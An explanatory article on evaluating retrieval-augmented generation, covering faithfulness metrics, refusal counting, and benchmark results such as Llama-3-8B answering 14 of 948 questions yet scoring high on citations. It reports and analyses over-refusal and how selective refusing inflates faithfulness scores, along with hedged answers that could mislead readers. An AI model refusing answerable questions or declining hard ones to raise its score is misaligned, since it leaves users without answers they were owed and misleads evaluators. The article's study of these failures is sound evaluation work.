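# Measuring refusals alongside faithfulness in retrieval-augmented systems

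## What are faithfulness, refusal and over-refusal?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever searches for passages that seem relevant to a question, and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from them instead of relying on its training alone. Organisations use RAG systems for material that was not in any model's training data, such as client files, product catalogues and recent news. Developers usually grade these systems on faithfulness, the degree to which the retrieved passages support the claims in an answer.

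A RAG system can also decline to answer. Often that is the right response because the documents do not contain what the user wants, but sometimes they do contain it and the refusal is needless. A faithfulness score is no help in distinguishing these cases, since a response that makes no claims has no unsupported claims. Evaluators who want to know whether a system is useful as well as careful therefore have to count refusals too, and count the needless ones separately.

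### One question through the pipeline

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" dates from 2020. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A retriever found the chunks closest to a question, and these were joined to the question and passed to the generator. Current systems keep this basic design and add stages to it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish between indexing documents before any question arrives, preparing the query, retrieving text, selecting evidence for the generator, and controlling the order of these steps. In the seven-stage pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the generator also attaches a citation to each claim.

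In an invented example, an employee asks a company's internal assistant, "How much parental leave do part-time staff get?" The developers had already split the staff handbook into passages and built a searchable index of them. The system turns the question into a search query, and the retriever returns five passages. One states that part-time staff with a year's service receive 16 weeks of parental leave. The other four are about sick pay and holidays. The system puts all five in a prompt with the question and some instructions.

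The instructions given to a model strongly affect whether it answers or refuses. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, recommends restricting the model to the supplied documents and explicitly permitting it to say it does not know. One sample prompt provides the wording: "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this."

The generator then produces either an answer ("16 weeks, after a year's service", with a citation to the passage) or a refusal. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) defines a refusal as a response with no claims or citations, only a general message that the model cannot respond to the question. The paper's example of a typical refusal is "I couldn't find an answer to your question in the search results".

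The generator can use only its prompt and what it retains from training. If the retriever had ranked the parental-leave passage sixth, a refusal would have been right given the five passages in the prompt but wrong given the whole handbook, and evaluators disagree about which standard to apply. In agentic systems, as Tang and colleagues describe them, the model determines at run time whether to search, what to search for and how often. An answer may therefore rest on passages from several searches, or on no passages at all, in which case there are no documents for it to be faithful to.

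### Faithfulness and correctness

An answer can be faithful without being true, and vice versa. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) break an answer into atomic claims, each a single statement that a checker can assess alone. They call a claim faithful if the retrieved documents entail it, and factually true if established, verifiable knowledge supports it.

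Suppose the company raised parental leave to 20 weeks in March and nobody updated the index. The answer "16 weeks" would still be faithful to the indexed documents, but it would be wrong. "20 weeks" would be correct but unfaithful, because the documents don't support it. Fadeeva and colleagues also point out that the generator can pick the wrong item from a good passage. For example, it might give the sick pay figure when the employee asked about parental leave. That figure is in the documents but doesn't answer the question.

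Retrieval-augmented systems sometimes give correct answers that the retrieved documents don't support. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system that Lewis and colleagues built was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer. Some of those answers may have relied on clues in the passages, but Lewis and colleagues also found signs that the generator could complete facts, such as book titles, from its training.

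Fadeeva and colleagues tested the opposite case, faithful answers to bad documents. They had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages with plausible errors in dates, people, places or events. They then measured how well a faithfulness score separated true answers from false ones, on a scale where zero means no better than random ordering. The faithfulness score achieved 0.23 on this scale when they replaced half the passages with unrelated ones, but about zero when they used the falsified passages. They tested only one small model on short factual questions, but the result is what we would expect from the definitions, since agreement with a document is not evidence of truth when the document is wrong.

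Researchers disagree about how much a true claim that the documents don't support should count against a system. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that it should not count as a hallucination. Song and colleagues require every claim to be derivable from the documents, though they grant that many applications expect the model to contribute its own knowledge. The better choice depends on what the documents are for. A company's own rules determine its parental leave, so a figure from anywhere else is a guess even if it is right. For a general-knowledge question, a correct answer from the model's training may serve the user well. Faithfulness in the strict sense, which many authors call grounding, concerns only whether the documents support the answer.

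### Refusals for lack of information and safety refusals

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, sorts the reasons language models decline questions into three groups: the question cannot be answered as it stands or from the context given, the model is not confident enough in its answer, or the question or answer conflicts with human values such as safety and privacy. The first two concern information, while the third produces safety refusals, where a system declines because the request or the retrieved text looks harmful.

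*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which tests when models decline to answer from flawed passages, makes the same distinction between "epistemic" refusals, which stem from unreliable information, and "compliance" refusals, which stem from policy. The instructions that researchers write for judge models (language models that grade other models' responses) also reflect this difference. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for workplace systems, counts a response as a refusal if it says that the model cannot answer from the provided context or that the model's knowledge is limited. The corresponding prompt in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a model that cannot answer "in the sense of will not".

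"Over-refusal" means different things in safety research and in work on grounding, which causes confusion. In safety research, it is the rejection of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, and in RAG systems harmful text among the passages can cause it. In work on grounding, it is the refusal of a question that the available information is enough to answer. If the employee asks which cleaning products must never be mixed and the assistant declines because the question touches on toxic gas, that is a safety refusal, even if the handbook has a page on the subject. If the assistant reports that it cannot find the parental-leave rule that is in its prompt, that is an informational over-refusal. A developer would fix the two faults in different ways, so a count that combines them is of little help. Wording alone will not distinguish them either. The prompt in *Steering Over-refusals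 Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* lists "I don't have" among the typical openings of a safety refusal, but Anthropic's sample reply for missing information begins the same way. The plain word "refusal" is best kept for responses that decline for lack of information.

Some responses fall between answering and refusing. Wen and colleagues describe partial abstention, in which a model responds that it cannot answer and then gives a guess anyway. Most benchmarks classify each response as either an answer or a refusal, but *MARO* (2026), a comparison of question-answering systems for Korean policy reports, has a separate category for hedged answers.

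### The table of outcomes

To tell a good refusal from a bad one, evaluators need test questions already sorted into answerable and unanswerable. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a large reading-comprehension dataset that added 53,775 unanswerable questions to an earlier one in which every question had an answer in the accompanying paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote the new questions to look answerable. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the treaty's name, and the Act is a plausible but wrong answer. Abstaining on an unanswerable question earned full marks, and 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions were unanswerable, so a program that always abstained scored 48.9 out of 100. The best system at the time scored 66.3, and people scored 89.5.

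RAG evaluation was slower to follow. In *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2025) observed that existing frameworks still concentrated on answerable queries and overlooked whether systems reject unanswerable ones. They also treat unanswerability as relative to a particular knowledge base. This makes sense in RAG because one company's handbook may settle the question about part-time staff while another's does not mention them. Song and colleagues set a fairly generous threshold: a question is answerable if the retrieved documents entail at least one of the claims in the reference answer. A question with three parts can therefore be answerable when the documents cover only one.

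Once each question has its label, every response falls into one of five cells. The letters stand for the number of questions in each.

| | Supported answer | Unsupported answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | *S* | *U* | *R* (over-refusal) |
| **Unanswerable question** | none | *M* (missed refusal) | *C* (correct refusal) |

The empty cell follows from the definition, because a question is answerable if the documents support a correct answer. A system can still respond to an unanswerable question with statements that are all in the documents but irrelevant, as with the Bald Eagle Protection Act. Such a response belongs under *M* because the documents do not support it as an answer to the question. A check of each claim in isolation may still pass it as faithful.

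Four rates come straight from the table:

- The over-refusal rate is *R* / (*S* + *U* + *R*), the share of answerable questions that the system refused.
- The missed-refusal rate is *M* / (*M* + *C*), the share of unanswerable questions that it answered.
- The answer rate is (*S* + *U* + *M*) / (*S* + *U* + *R* + *M* + *C*), the share of all questions that it answered. One minus this figure is the overall refusal rate.
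- The supported-answer rate is *S* / (*S* + *U* + *R*), the share of answerable questions that received a correct, supported answer. As the parental-leave case shows, an evaluator has to check correctness as well as support before counting an answer here.

Over-refusal and supported-answer rates have the same denominator, but they do not add up to one because neither counts the unsupported answers, *U*, in its numerator. If a developer makes a system refuse less often, the over-refusal rate falls whether the answers that replace the refusals are supported or unsupported.

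Papers use different names for these quantities. Muhamed and colleagues call the over-refusal rate the "false refusal rate", and Wen and colleagues list it as an "over-conservativeness score". The answer rate is called "coverage" in the survey and "answered ratio" in the work of Song and colleagues. Even terms that sound alike can have different denominators. Wen and colleagues have a table with nearly the same layout, but its columns record whether an answer was correct instead of whether the documents supported it. Their "abstention recall" divides correct refusals by all the cases in which the model should have abstained, including wrong answers to answerable questions. The missed-refusal rate leaves those wrong answers out, so it differs from one minus abstention recall and is usually smaller.

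A model can have a low rate of one error and a high rate of another. On the single-document half of RefusalBench, Muhamed and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but refused 62.8% of the answerable questions. Those answerable questions had been deliberately made slightly unclear, in ways a competent model should be able to handle, so GPT-4o would probably refuse fewer of them if the text were unaltered.

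### Two invented systems

The following counts are invented to make the arithmetic of refusals easy to follow. Two systems receive the same 1,000 questions, of which 700 are answerable and 300 are not. We assume that every supported answer is correct.

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, supported answer | 190 | 610 |
| Answerable, unsupported answer | 6 | 50 |
| Answerable, refused | 504 | 40 |
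| Unanswerable, answered without support | 4 | 60 |
| Unanswerable, refused | 296 | 240 |
| **All questions** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

System A answers 200 questions and refuses 800, while System B answers 720 and refuses 280. System A gives 10 unsupported answers and System B gives 110. Of the 700 questions that can be answered from the documents, System A refuses 504 and System B refuses 40.

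## How can a system that rarely answers score well on faithfulness?

System A refuses 800 of its 1,000 questions and scores 95% on faithfulness. System B gives more than three times as many supported answers and scores 85%. Both scores are the number of supported answers divided by the number of answers, 190/200 for System A and 610/720 for System B. Neither fraction includes refusals, so the 504 answerable questions that System A refused do not lower its score.

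### From claims to a score

Most evaluation tools score the individual claims in an answer instead of passing or failing it as a whole. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a documentation page for a widely used evaluation library, describes three steps. A judge model lists the claims in the response, then checks whether the retrieved passages support each one. The score is the supported share:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

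In the page's worked example, someone asks where and when Einstein was born. The retrieved passage describes him as a German-born physicist with a birth date of 14 March 1879. The answer gives Germany and 20 March 1879. The passage supports only the first of these two claims, so the score is 0.5.

The same formula appears in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The *FaithfulnessEvaluator* in Haystack, another RAG toolkit, scores each statement 0 or 1 in much the same way. Tools differ in the details of the check. Ragas lets developers replace the judge model in the second step with a small classifier trained to detect hallucinations. DeepEval, another evaluation library, counts ambiguous claims as faithful unless the developer changes a setting, so a vague answer can score well too.

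An evaluator can score a whole system by averaging its response scores or by pooling all the claims into one fraction, which gives long answers more weight. A stricter option is to pass an answer only if every claim in it has support, and report the share of answers that pass. An answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim scores 0.9 by the claim-level formula but fails the answer-level test. The figures for Systems A and B are answer-level because the hypothetical counts behind them are of whole answers.

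### Zero divided by zero

If the assistant replies "I couldn't find an answer in the handbook", it makes no claim about parental leave. The formula then divides zero supported claims by zero total claims, so the result is undefined.

Written definitions of faithfulness give a different result from the formula. Under the Ragas definition, a response is faithful if the retrieved context can support all its claims, and in 2024 lecture slides from Stanford, a response is grounded if and only if every claim in it can be attributed to a document. A refusal makes no claims, so it meets both definitions, because in logic a statement about every member of an empty set is true. The Ragas page therefore has a definition that makes a refusal fully faithful and a formula that gives it no score, with no rule for choosing between them.

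An evaluator can leave refusals out of the average, score them 1, or score them 0. The table applies each convention to the two invented systems, to a system that always refuses, and to an ideal system that gives supported answers to all 700 answerable questions and refuses the other 300.

| Treatment of refusals | System A | System B | Always refuses | Ideal system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 95.0% | 84.7% | no score | 100% |
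| Scored 1 | 99.0% | 89.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Scored 0 | 19.0% | 61.0% | 0% | 70% |

Giving each refusal a faithfulness score of 1 rewards refusing more than any other way of scoring refusals. A system can then raise its expected score by declining any question it might get wrong, even if the chance is small. A system that never answers gets the same score as the ideal system.

Leaving refusals out of the average rewards them less. A refusal then raises the score only if the answer it replaces would have been less faithful than the system's other answers. But a system that gives one supported answer and refuses everything else still scores 100%. Pooling claims across answers also excludes refusals automatically, because a refusal adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator.

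If refusals score 0, System B comes out far ahead of System A, which seems right, but correct refusals also lower the score. A system that gave supported answers to the 700 answerable questions and invented answers to the other 300 would score 70%, the same as the ideal system, which would refuse those 300. Developers who optimised for this score would have no reason to make a system refuse when the documents lack an answer. The supported-answer rate, which is 27.1% for System A and 87.1% for System B, does not penalise correct refusals. Unlike the faithfulness formula, however, it requires labels showing which questions are answerable.

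### How evaluation tools treat refusals

*Getting nan(not a number) when evaluating faithfulness* (2024) is a bug report about version 0.1.3 of Ragas. The user aldrinjenson reported sometimes getting "NaN", the value that software returns for an undefined number, after asking questions that the documents did not cover. A maintainer replied that this was deliberate for responses such as "sorry not possible", because such an answer is not unfaithful and should not get a score. The prompt for extracting claims was consistent with this reply, since it included an example in which an apology for not answering produces an empty list. If the code that averages the scores skips NaN values, the average excludes refusals.

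The discussion also shows that NaN values are not a reliable count of refusals. Several users got NaN for proper answers, mostly with weaker judge models that failed to return their output in the required format. In one logged case, the judge correctly extracted a claim about the first Super Bowl, then generated made-up questions and answers until it reached its length limit. Ragas could not parse the output and returned NaN.

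Langfuse makes monitoring tools for language-model applications. Its guide *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* holds that statements of inability are not claims and that judges must not penalise them. A refusal therefore cannot score 0 and must either score 1 or receive no score.

Other tools leave more to the judge model. TruLens splits a response into sentences and checks each against the source, so a one-sentence refusal has a denominator of one instead of zero. Its score depends on how the judge's instructions treat a sentence such as "I couldn't find an answer". Haystack reports an average across all questions, which seems to require a score for every response, but its documentation does not specify the score for an answer with no statements.

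Two tools may give different faithfulness scores only because they treat refusals differently. A developer can check how a tool treats them by scoring a bare refusal twice, once with passages that contain the answer and once with passages that don't. If both runs give 1, or both give no score, the tool does not distinguish a needless refusal from a correct one.

### The selection effect

Refusals affect the faithfulness score even when an evaluator leaves them out, because they determine which answers are scored. Suppose that for each question there is some probability that the system's answer would be supported. The expected faithfulness score is the average of those probabilities over the questions answered. If the system refuses at random, the expected average stays the same because every question is equally likely to drop out, but if it refuses the questions where its answer is least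 likely to be supported, the average rises.

The next table applies several refusal policies to System B, starting from its original 720 answers.

| What System B refuses, beyond its original refusals | Answers | Supported answers | Faithfulness | Supported-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 720 | 610 | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Half of the 720, at random | 360 | 305 (expected) | 84.7% | 43.6% |
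| The 60 unanswerable questions it had answered | 660 | 610 | 92.4% | 87.1% |
| All 110 questions it had answered without support | 610 | 610 | 100% | 87.1% |
| Those 110 and 600 more | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.4% |

Part of this effect is desirable. When System B stops answering the 60 unanswerable questions, its faithfulness rises by almost eight points and no user loses a supported answer. The problem is in the last row, where the system withholds 600 good answers and its score does not change. Random refusals also leave expected faithfulness at 84.7%, even though they halve the number of supported answers.

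A system can lower its faithfulness score by refusing, but only if it declines questions it would have answered more faithfully than average. Developers have little reason to build such a system.

Frequent refusals also make the score less reliable. If System B answered only 20 of its 720 questions, chosen at random, its expected faithfulness would still be 84.7%, but about one time in six it would score 95% or more by luck.

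### Fourteen answers out of 948

Song and colleagues reported an example in 2024. They prompted language models with questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, along with the top five retrieved documents for each question and two worked examples with cited answers. Meta's Llama-3-8B, a small model, answered 14 of the 948 questions (1.48%). It scored 86.5 out of 100 for citation quality and 3.0 for answer correctness.

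The citation score combines how often the cited documents fully support a statement with how often each citation is relevant to the statement it accompanies. The paper's main text describes the result as an average across all samples, but the appendix formulas divide by the number of answered questions, so the 934 refusals had no effect on the score of 86.5.

Answer correctness was so low because its formula does penalize refusals. Song and colleagues measure what share of the reference claims found in the documents appears in each answer. They average this share over the questions the model answered and again over all the answerable questions, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. The published score of 3.0 implies averages of about 67% and 1.5%, so the few answers the model gave were fairly good. The paper's separate score for refusals implies that 13 of the 14 answers were to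 answerable questions. There were 610 answerable questions, so the model refused the other 597, an over-refusal rate of 98%.

Anyone choosing a model by its citation score would have picked the one that rarely answered over a much more useful one. The same Llama model, trained with a method called FRONT to cite its sources better, answered 99% of the ASQA questions and scored 62.3 for correctness. Its citation score was only 66.1, 20 points below that of the model that rarely answered.

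With only 14 answers, one answer could move the citation score by as much as seven points. The same prompted model's results on three other question sets show how unstable such scores are. The sets are QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers; ELI5, which asks for long explanations; and ExpertQA, whose questions were written by experts.

| Question set | Questions answered | Citation score | Answer correctness |
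|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 1.48% | 86.5 | 3.0 |
| ExpertQA | 0.65% | 69.5 | 2.8 |
| QAMPARI | 3.90% | 20.2 | 5.9 |
| ELI5 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Refusing nearly every question can produce a high grounding score but does not guarantee one. On QAMPARI, the prompted model answered 39 of 1,000 questions and the FRONT version answered all of them, yet their citation scores were 20.2 and 20.4. On ELI5, the prompted model gave no answers, so its average was undefined, and the paper's table reports it as 0. If it had given one well-cited answer and refused the other 999 questions, it would have scored 100.

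Song and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on two versions of their own dataset, one with unanswerable questions for which refusal was the preferred response and one without those questions. The model trained without refusals answered every ASQA question and scored 81.4 for citations, while the one trained with them answered 56% and scored 88.3. The two models learned from different data, so selective answering may not account for the whole difference. Some of the extra refusals were clearly right, since 338 of the questions were unanswerable. But the published scores imply that 194 of the second model's 413 refusals were of answerable questions, which its higher citation score doesn't show.

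These models are old and small, so their refusal behavior is poor evidence about current models. But a system that rarely answers can still do well on any score that averages over answers only. Song and colleagues responded by combining the citation score with measures of correctness and refusal. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also treats proper refusal as part of the training problem, and notes that much of the work on models that search while they reason has not focused on it.

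### When faithfulness is enough

A defender of the metric could fairly reply that faithfulness was never meant to measure usefulness. Ragas' *Metrics*, an older reference page, lists response relevancy as a separate measure that penalises incomplete or redundant answers. Separate scores help developers see whether faithfulness or relevancy has gone wrong. As Langfuse emphasises, faithfulness also has the practical advantage of needing no reference answers, so developers can measure it on unlabelled live traffic.

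Response relevancy, another standard metric, doesn't cover refusals either, which weakens the reply. It uses the question and the response but not the retrieved passages, so it can't distinguish a needless refusal from a correct one. A developer could measure both faithfulness and response relevancy and still not know whether the assistant was right to say it couldn't find the parental-leave rule.

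Faithfulness is enough on its own when only existing answers are being evaluated. A lawyer reviewing a drafted memo wants to know whether the cited cases support its statements, and the questions the system declined don't affect that check. Faithfulness is also enough for an automatic filter that scores each answer before a user sees it, although the filter's effect on the number of answers has to be measured separately.

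Faithfulness alone is also enough for comparing systems that answer the same questions. The test may require every system to answer every question, or the evaluator may compare only the questions that all of them answered. The second approach removes the advantage that System A gets from choosing easier questions than System B, but it covers at most 200 of the 1,000 questions and doesn't show how either system would do on the rest.

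When a system changes over time, its faithfulness score is a reliable guide only while its answer rate holds steady. If a developer adds an instruction that lets the model say it does not know, as Anthropic recommends, and faithfulness rises from 85% to 95%, the answers may have improved or the model may have stopped attempting the harder questions. Faults elsewhere in the system can also cause refusals. Trustwise, a vendor of evaluation software, describes models replying that the context lacks the information when the source documents contain it, because the retriever failed to select the right passages. If an update to the search index made such failures more common, the assistant would refuse more often, and its faithfulness score could stay the same or even rise.

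## How do evaluators decide that a response is a wrong refusal?

To call a refusal wrong, an evaluator must label both whether the question was answerable and whether the response refused to answer it. Evaluators often can't determine either from the transcript alone. For example, "I couldn't find this in the handbook" may be a needless refusal or an accurate report of a failed search, and a response that opens that way may still go on to give an answer.

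### Answerable from what?

In the earlier example, the retriever ranks the parental-leave passage sixth and passes on only the top five, so the assistant replies that it can't find the answer. Whether the evaluator counts this as a wrong refusal depends on what information they think the assistant had.

| Answerable from | Verdict on the refusal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The whole corpus | Wrong | The handbook contains the rule |
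| The retrieved passages | Right | None of the five passages contains it |
| The model's own knowledge | Wrong or right | The model may or may not have learned the rule in training |

The corpus standard matches the user's experience, since the employee doesn't care which component failed. The passage standard isolates the generator, and Song and colleagues use it because they wanted a score that a weak retriever could not lower. *EnterpriseRAG* also defines its knowledge gaps relative to the retrieved documents. A developer who has only the corpus score knows that users are missing answers but not whether to repair the search or the generator.

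*MARO*, the comparison of systems for Korean policy reports, shows how much the two standards can differ. It includes 90 questions that can be answered from the corpus, and in the first of three runs a plain RAG system refused 18 of them. For 8 of those 18, the retriever had found at least one of the passages that the benchmark lists as evidence. It had found all of them for only one question, a comparison of commuting times, which the system refused in every run. The generator is clearly at fault for that refusal and arguably for the other seven, while the remaining ten followed searches that found none of the listed passages. The generator may be at fault for some of those ten too, because the reports often repeat the same facts in passages that the benchmark does not list.

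The model's own knowledge is the hardest standard to apply. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the retrieved text was insufficient. If the models had refused those questions, the refusals would have been right by the passage standard but, in many cases, needless by this one. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the model knew it. Some of the questions were yes-or-no, where a guess succeeds half the time, and in others the model filled a gap in the passages with a remembered fact. To apply this standard, an evaluator has to ask the model the same questions without any documents.

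### Rules for labelling questions

Song and colleagues treat a question as answerable if the passages entail at least one claim in a reference answer. Joren and colleagues don't use a reference answer. They call a context sufficient if some answer would be plausible given the information in it, where "plausible" means an answer of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. A context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, a passage that only places Ali in Paris is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

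These rules can give opposite labels. Suppose the index still has the old figure of 16 weeks' leave and the reference answer has the new one, 20 weeks. Under the rule of Song and colleagues, the question is unanswerable, so a refusal is right. Under the definition of Joren and colleagues, the context is sufficient because it contains a plausible, though false, answer, so a refusal is wrong. The labels are reversed when the passages cover only one part of a three-part question. Song and colleagues count the question as answerable, so a refusal is wrong, but Joren and colleagues count the context as insufficient because it lacks the information for a definitive answer, so a refusal is right.

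Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts, then tested four automatic methods on the same pairs. The error counts below are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Method | Needs a reference answer? | Accuracy | Sufficient contexts missed (of 62) | Insufficient contexts accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example | No | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
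| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | No | 87.8% | 4 | 10 |
| TRUE, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 17 | 3 |
| Search for the answer's wording | Yes | 80.9% | 15 | 7 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the entailment model, which only checks whether the context supports one particular answer. The best rater's 93% accuracy comes from a small sample, so its accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%.

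Searching the retrieved documents for the reference answer's wording can mislabel a question as answerable. Song and colleagues give the example of a question about how many state parks Virginia has, for which the reference answer is 38. One retrieved document mentions 38 miles of the Appalachian Trail, so the search finds "38" and the question is labeled answerable. To prevent this, they run the TRUE model on every match. They don't run it when there is no match, so an answer that the passages phrase differently counts as absent.

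Without the extra check, the number of answerable questions rises from 610 to 779 out of 948 on ASQA and from 295 to 586 out of 1,000 on QAMPARI. With the stricter labels, 194 of the 413 ASQA refusals by the Llama model trained to refuse were wrong. Its over-refusal rate, the share of answerable questions it refused, was therefore 31.8%. The scores that Song and colleagues published for the looser labels imply 293 wrong refusals and a rate of 37.6%, even though the model answered the same number of questions.

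Even a good rater can distort a low over-refusal rate. Suppose a rater with Gemini's error rates labelled the 1,000 questions put to the invented System B, and its mistakes were unrelated to which questions B refused. It would correctly label about 655 of the 700 answerable questions and mislabel about 23 of the 300 unanswerable ones as answerable. B would have refused about 37 of those 655 and 18 of those 23, so its measured over-refusal rate would be about 8% instead of 5.7%. Nearly a third of the refusals counted as wrong would actually be correct.

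Human labels can also be unreliable, particularly when they claim that a corpus does not contain something. Each of the ten unanswerable questions in *MARO* comes with a record of the search that failed to find an answer, and an expert checked them. *MARO* still concedes that these records don't rule out an answer under some reading of the question.

### Questions with half an answer

Many questions fall between answerable and unanswerable. *The RAT* (2026), which models retrieval and generation together, counts a retrieval as partial when it finds some but not all of the relevant documents. For one pairing of dataset and retriever, 56% of retrievals were partial. Systems abstained less often on partial retrievals than on failed ones, and less often still on complete ones, a difference that a yes-or-no label would have hidden.

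Sometimes the documents support an answer that is correct but too general. *CLADE* (2026) gave models web-style pages that named the specific answer, named only the broader family it belonged to, or named neither. Three small models abstained much less often when the page named only the family than when it named neither. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 83.8% to 55.3%. Many of the extra answers were wrong. When a page named the specific answer, 84–95% of the models' answers were correct, compared with 46–59% when it named only the family. These tests were multiple-choice. On 120 questions without options, no model found the exact answer from a page that named only the family, but 17.5–45% of responses gave the family. Such a response is faithful and may be useful, but it is hard to classify as either "answered" or "refused".

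When a question has several parts, an evaluator can label each part separately. If the employee asks how long parental leave lasts and whether it affects a bonus, and the handbook covers only the first, the best response answers the first part and declines the second. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) evaluates models on questions like this, where they should abstain on some parts and answer the rest. A single label for the whole response can't show whether the model handled each part correctly.

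Access rights create another kind of partial answer. In *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026), the full corpus may answer a task while the documents the system is authorised to read answer only part of it. *Partial Evidence Bench* argues that a partial answer can be useful if it makes clear that evidence is missing. Rewarding only abstention would penalise that response, and rewarding only answer quality would encourage a system to present a partial answer as complete. For a company assistant, "the corpus" should therefore mean the documents that the particular user is allowed to see.

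### Recognising a refusal

The simplest way to find refusals is to search for a phrase, which works when the prompt dictates the phrase. Song and colleagues told models to refuse with one exact sentence and nothing else. The models generally complied, so a fuzzy text match was enough. Two human annotators found that the same method performed poorly when the prompt did not dictate the wording. In one case, a model asked who killed the man in *Thelma and Louise* replied that the film does not clearly identify a killer, described the ending, and added that the search results gave no clear answer. The text match classified this as an answer, but the annotators called it a refusal, as did GPT-4o, the judge that replaced the text match.

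Evaluators can avoid interpreting a response's wording by requiring the model to state its decision in a fixed format. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of small RAG models, required every output to have a decision field containing either "answer" or "abstain", along with the answer text, a confidence from 0 to 100 and the reasoning. A script can then count the decisions. The evaluator still needs a rule for outputs marked "abstain" that also contain an answer. Forcing an explicit choice may also change how often a model refuses, in which case the count would not apply to a product that replies in ordinary sentences.

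Judge models can handle any wording, but their verdicts depend on the definition in their instructions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge prompt that defines abstention to include expressions of high uncertainty, and an answer as a response that lacks sufficient caveats. With that prompt, a judge might well count "16 weeks, though I'm not sure this covers your contract" as abstaining, even though it gives the employee the right figure. The prompt is suited to checking whether models show caution on questions with no straightforward answer, but on answerable questions it would inflate the over-refusal rate of any system with a cautious tone.

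### Hedged answers in the Korean study

*MARO* has a separate category for hedged answers, which acknowledge that evidence is missing but continue anyway. One question was about the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for its on-demand bus service, a figure the reports do not contain. The study's multi-agent system wrote that the documents did not state the figure, then gave the city's general bus subsidies for 2019 and 2020, which a hurried policy researcher could easily mistake for the requested budget.

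A script codes a response as a clean refusal if it contains the Korean for "cannot be confirmed" and is under 400 characters long. It codes longer responses with that phrase as hedges, along with responses that contain any of seven other phrases about missing information. It codes all other responses as answers. The table shows the first run for three of the systems. In the guarded version, a filter replaces an answer with a refusal when a checking model finds that fewer than half of the answer's claims are supported.

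| System | 10 unanswerable questions: refused / hedged / answered | 90 answerable questions: refused / hedged / answered | Missed-refusal rate if hedges count as refusals | Missed-refusal rate if hedges count as answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 10 / 0 / 0 | 18 / 0 / 72 | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-agent | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 89 | 10% | 100% |
| Multi-agent, guarded | 7 / 3 / 0 | 11 / 1 / 78 | 0% | 30% |

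The multi-agent system handles nine of the ten unanswerable questions properly if hedges count as refusals, but none if they count as answers. The over-refusal rates barely change, because the systems seldom hedged on answerable questions. Adding the guard, which acts on a faithfulness score, turned most of the hedges into clean refusals, but the system then also refused 11 answerable questions, up from none. All the rates in the last two columns are rough because there were only ten unanswerable questions.

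The script has a bias that the table doesn't show. It looks for the refusal phrase that the plain system's prompt dictated, so a short, clean refusal worded differently would be counted as a hedge or an answer. Even so, it agreed with human reviewers on 67 of 80 verdicts about whether a response to an unanswerable question had refused. Half of those responses came from the plain system, which always refused, and half from the multi-agent system, which never cleanly did. The judge model's own verdict agreed with the reviewers on only 45, and tossing a coin would have matched about 40. The judge in *EnterpriseRAG* did far better, matching human labels on 88% of 150 samples, though those covered more than refusals.

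People can also confuse the two labels. One of the six reviewers in *MARO* at first read the refusal question as "would refusing be appropriate?" instead of "did the response refuse?" and had to rate ten questions again.

The treatment of refusals also affected how the systems compared on accuracy. The judge scored correctness from 0 to 2. On the 90 answerable questions, averaged over three runs, the multi-agent system led plain RAG by 0.14 points, with a margin of error that excluded zero. When the ten unanswerable questions were included, where a clean refusal could earn full marks, the lead shrank to 0.06 and the margin included zero. With a different generator, the multi-agent system trailed by 0.12, again within the margin of error. The judge also gave identical answers different average scores, 1.54 and 1.50, depending on whether it could see the record of the system's internal checks.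 Only the multi-agent system's lead in completeness persisted under every protocol.

### Testing the judge

An evaluator can test a judge on responses whose correct labels are already known. *GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) contains 144 such tests, with 16 variations on each of nine questions. The variations slightly change the reference documents or the answer, so the same refusal is right in one test and wrong in another. The tests include bare refusals, refusals followed by related information, and refusals followed by off-topic information.

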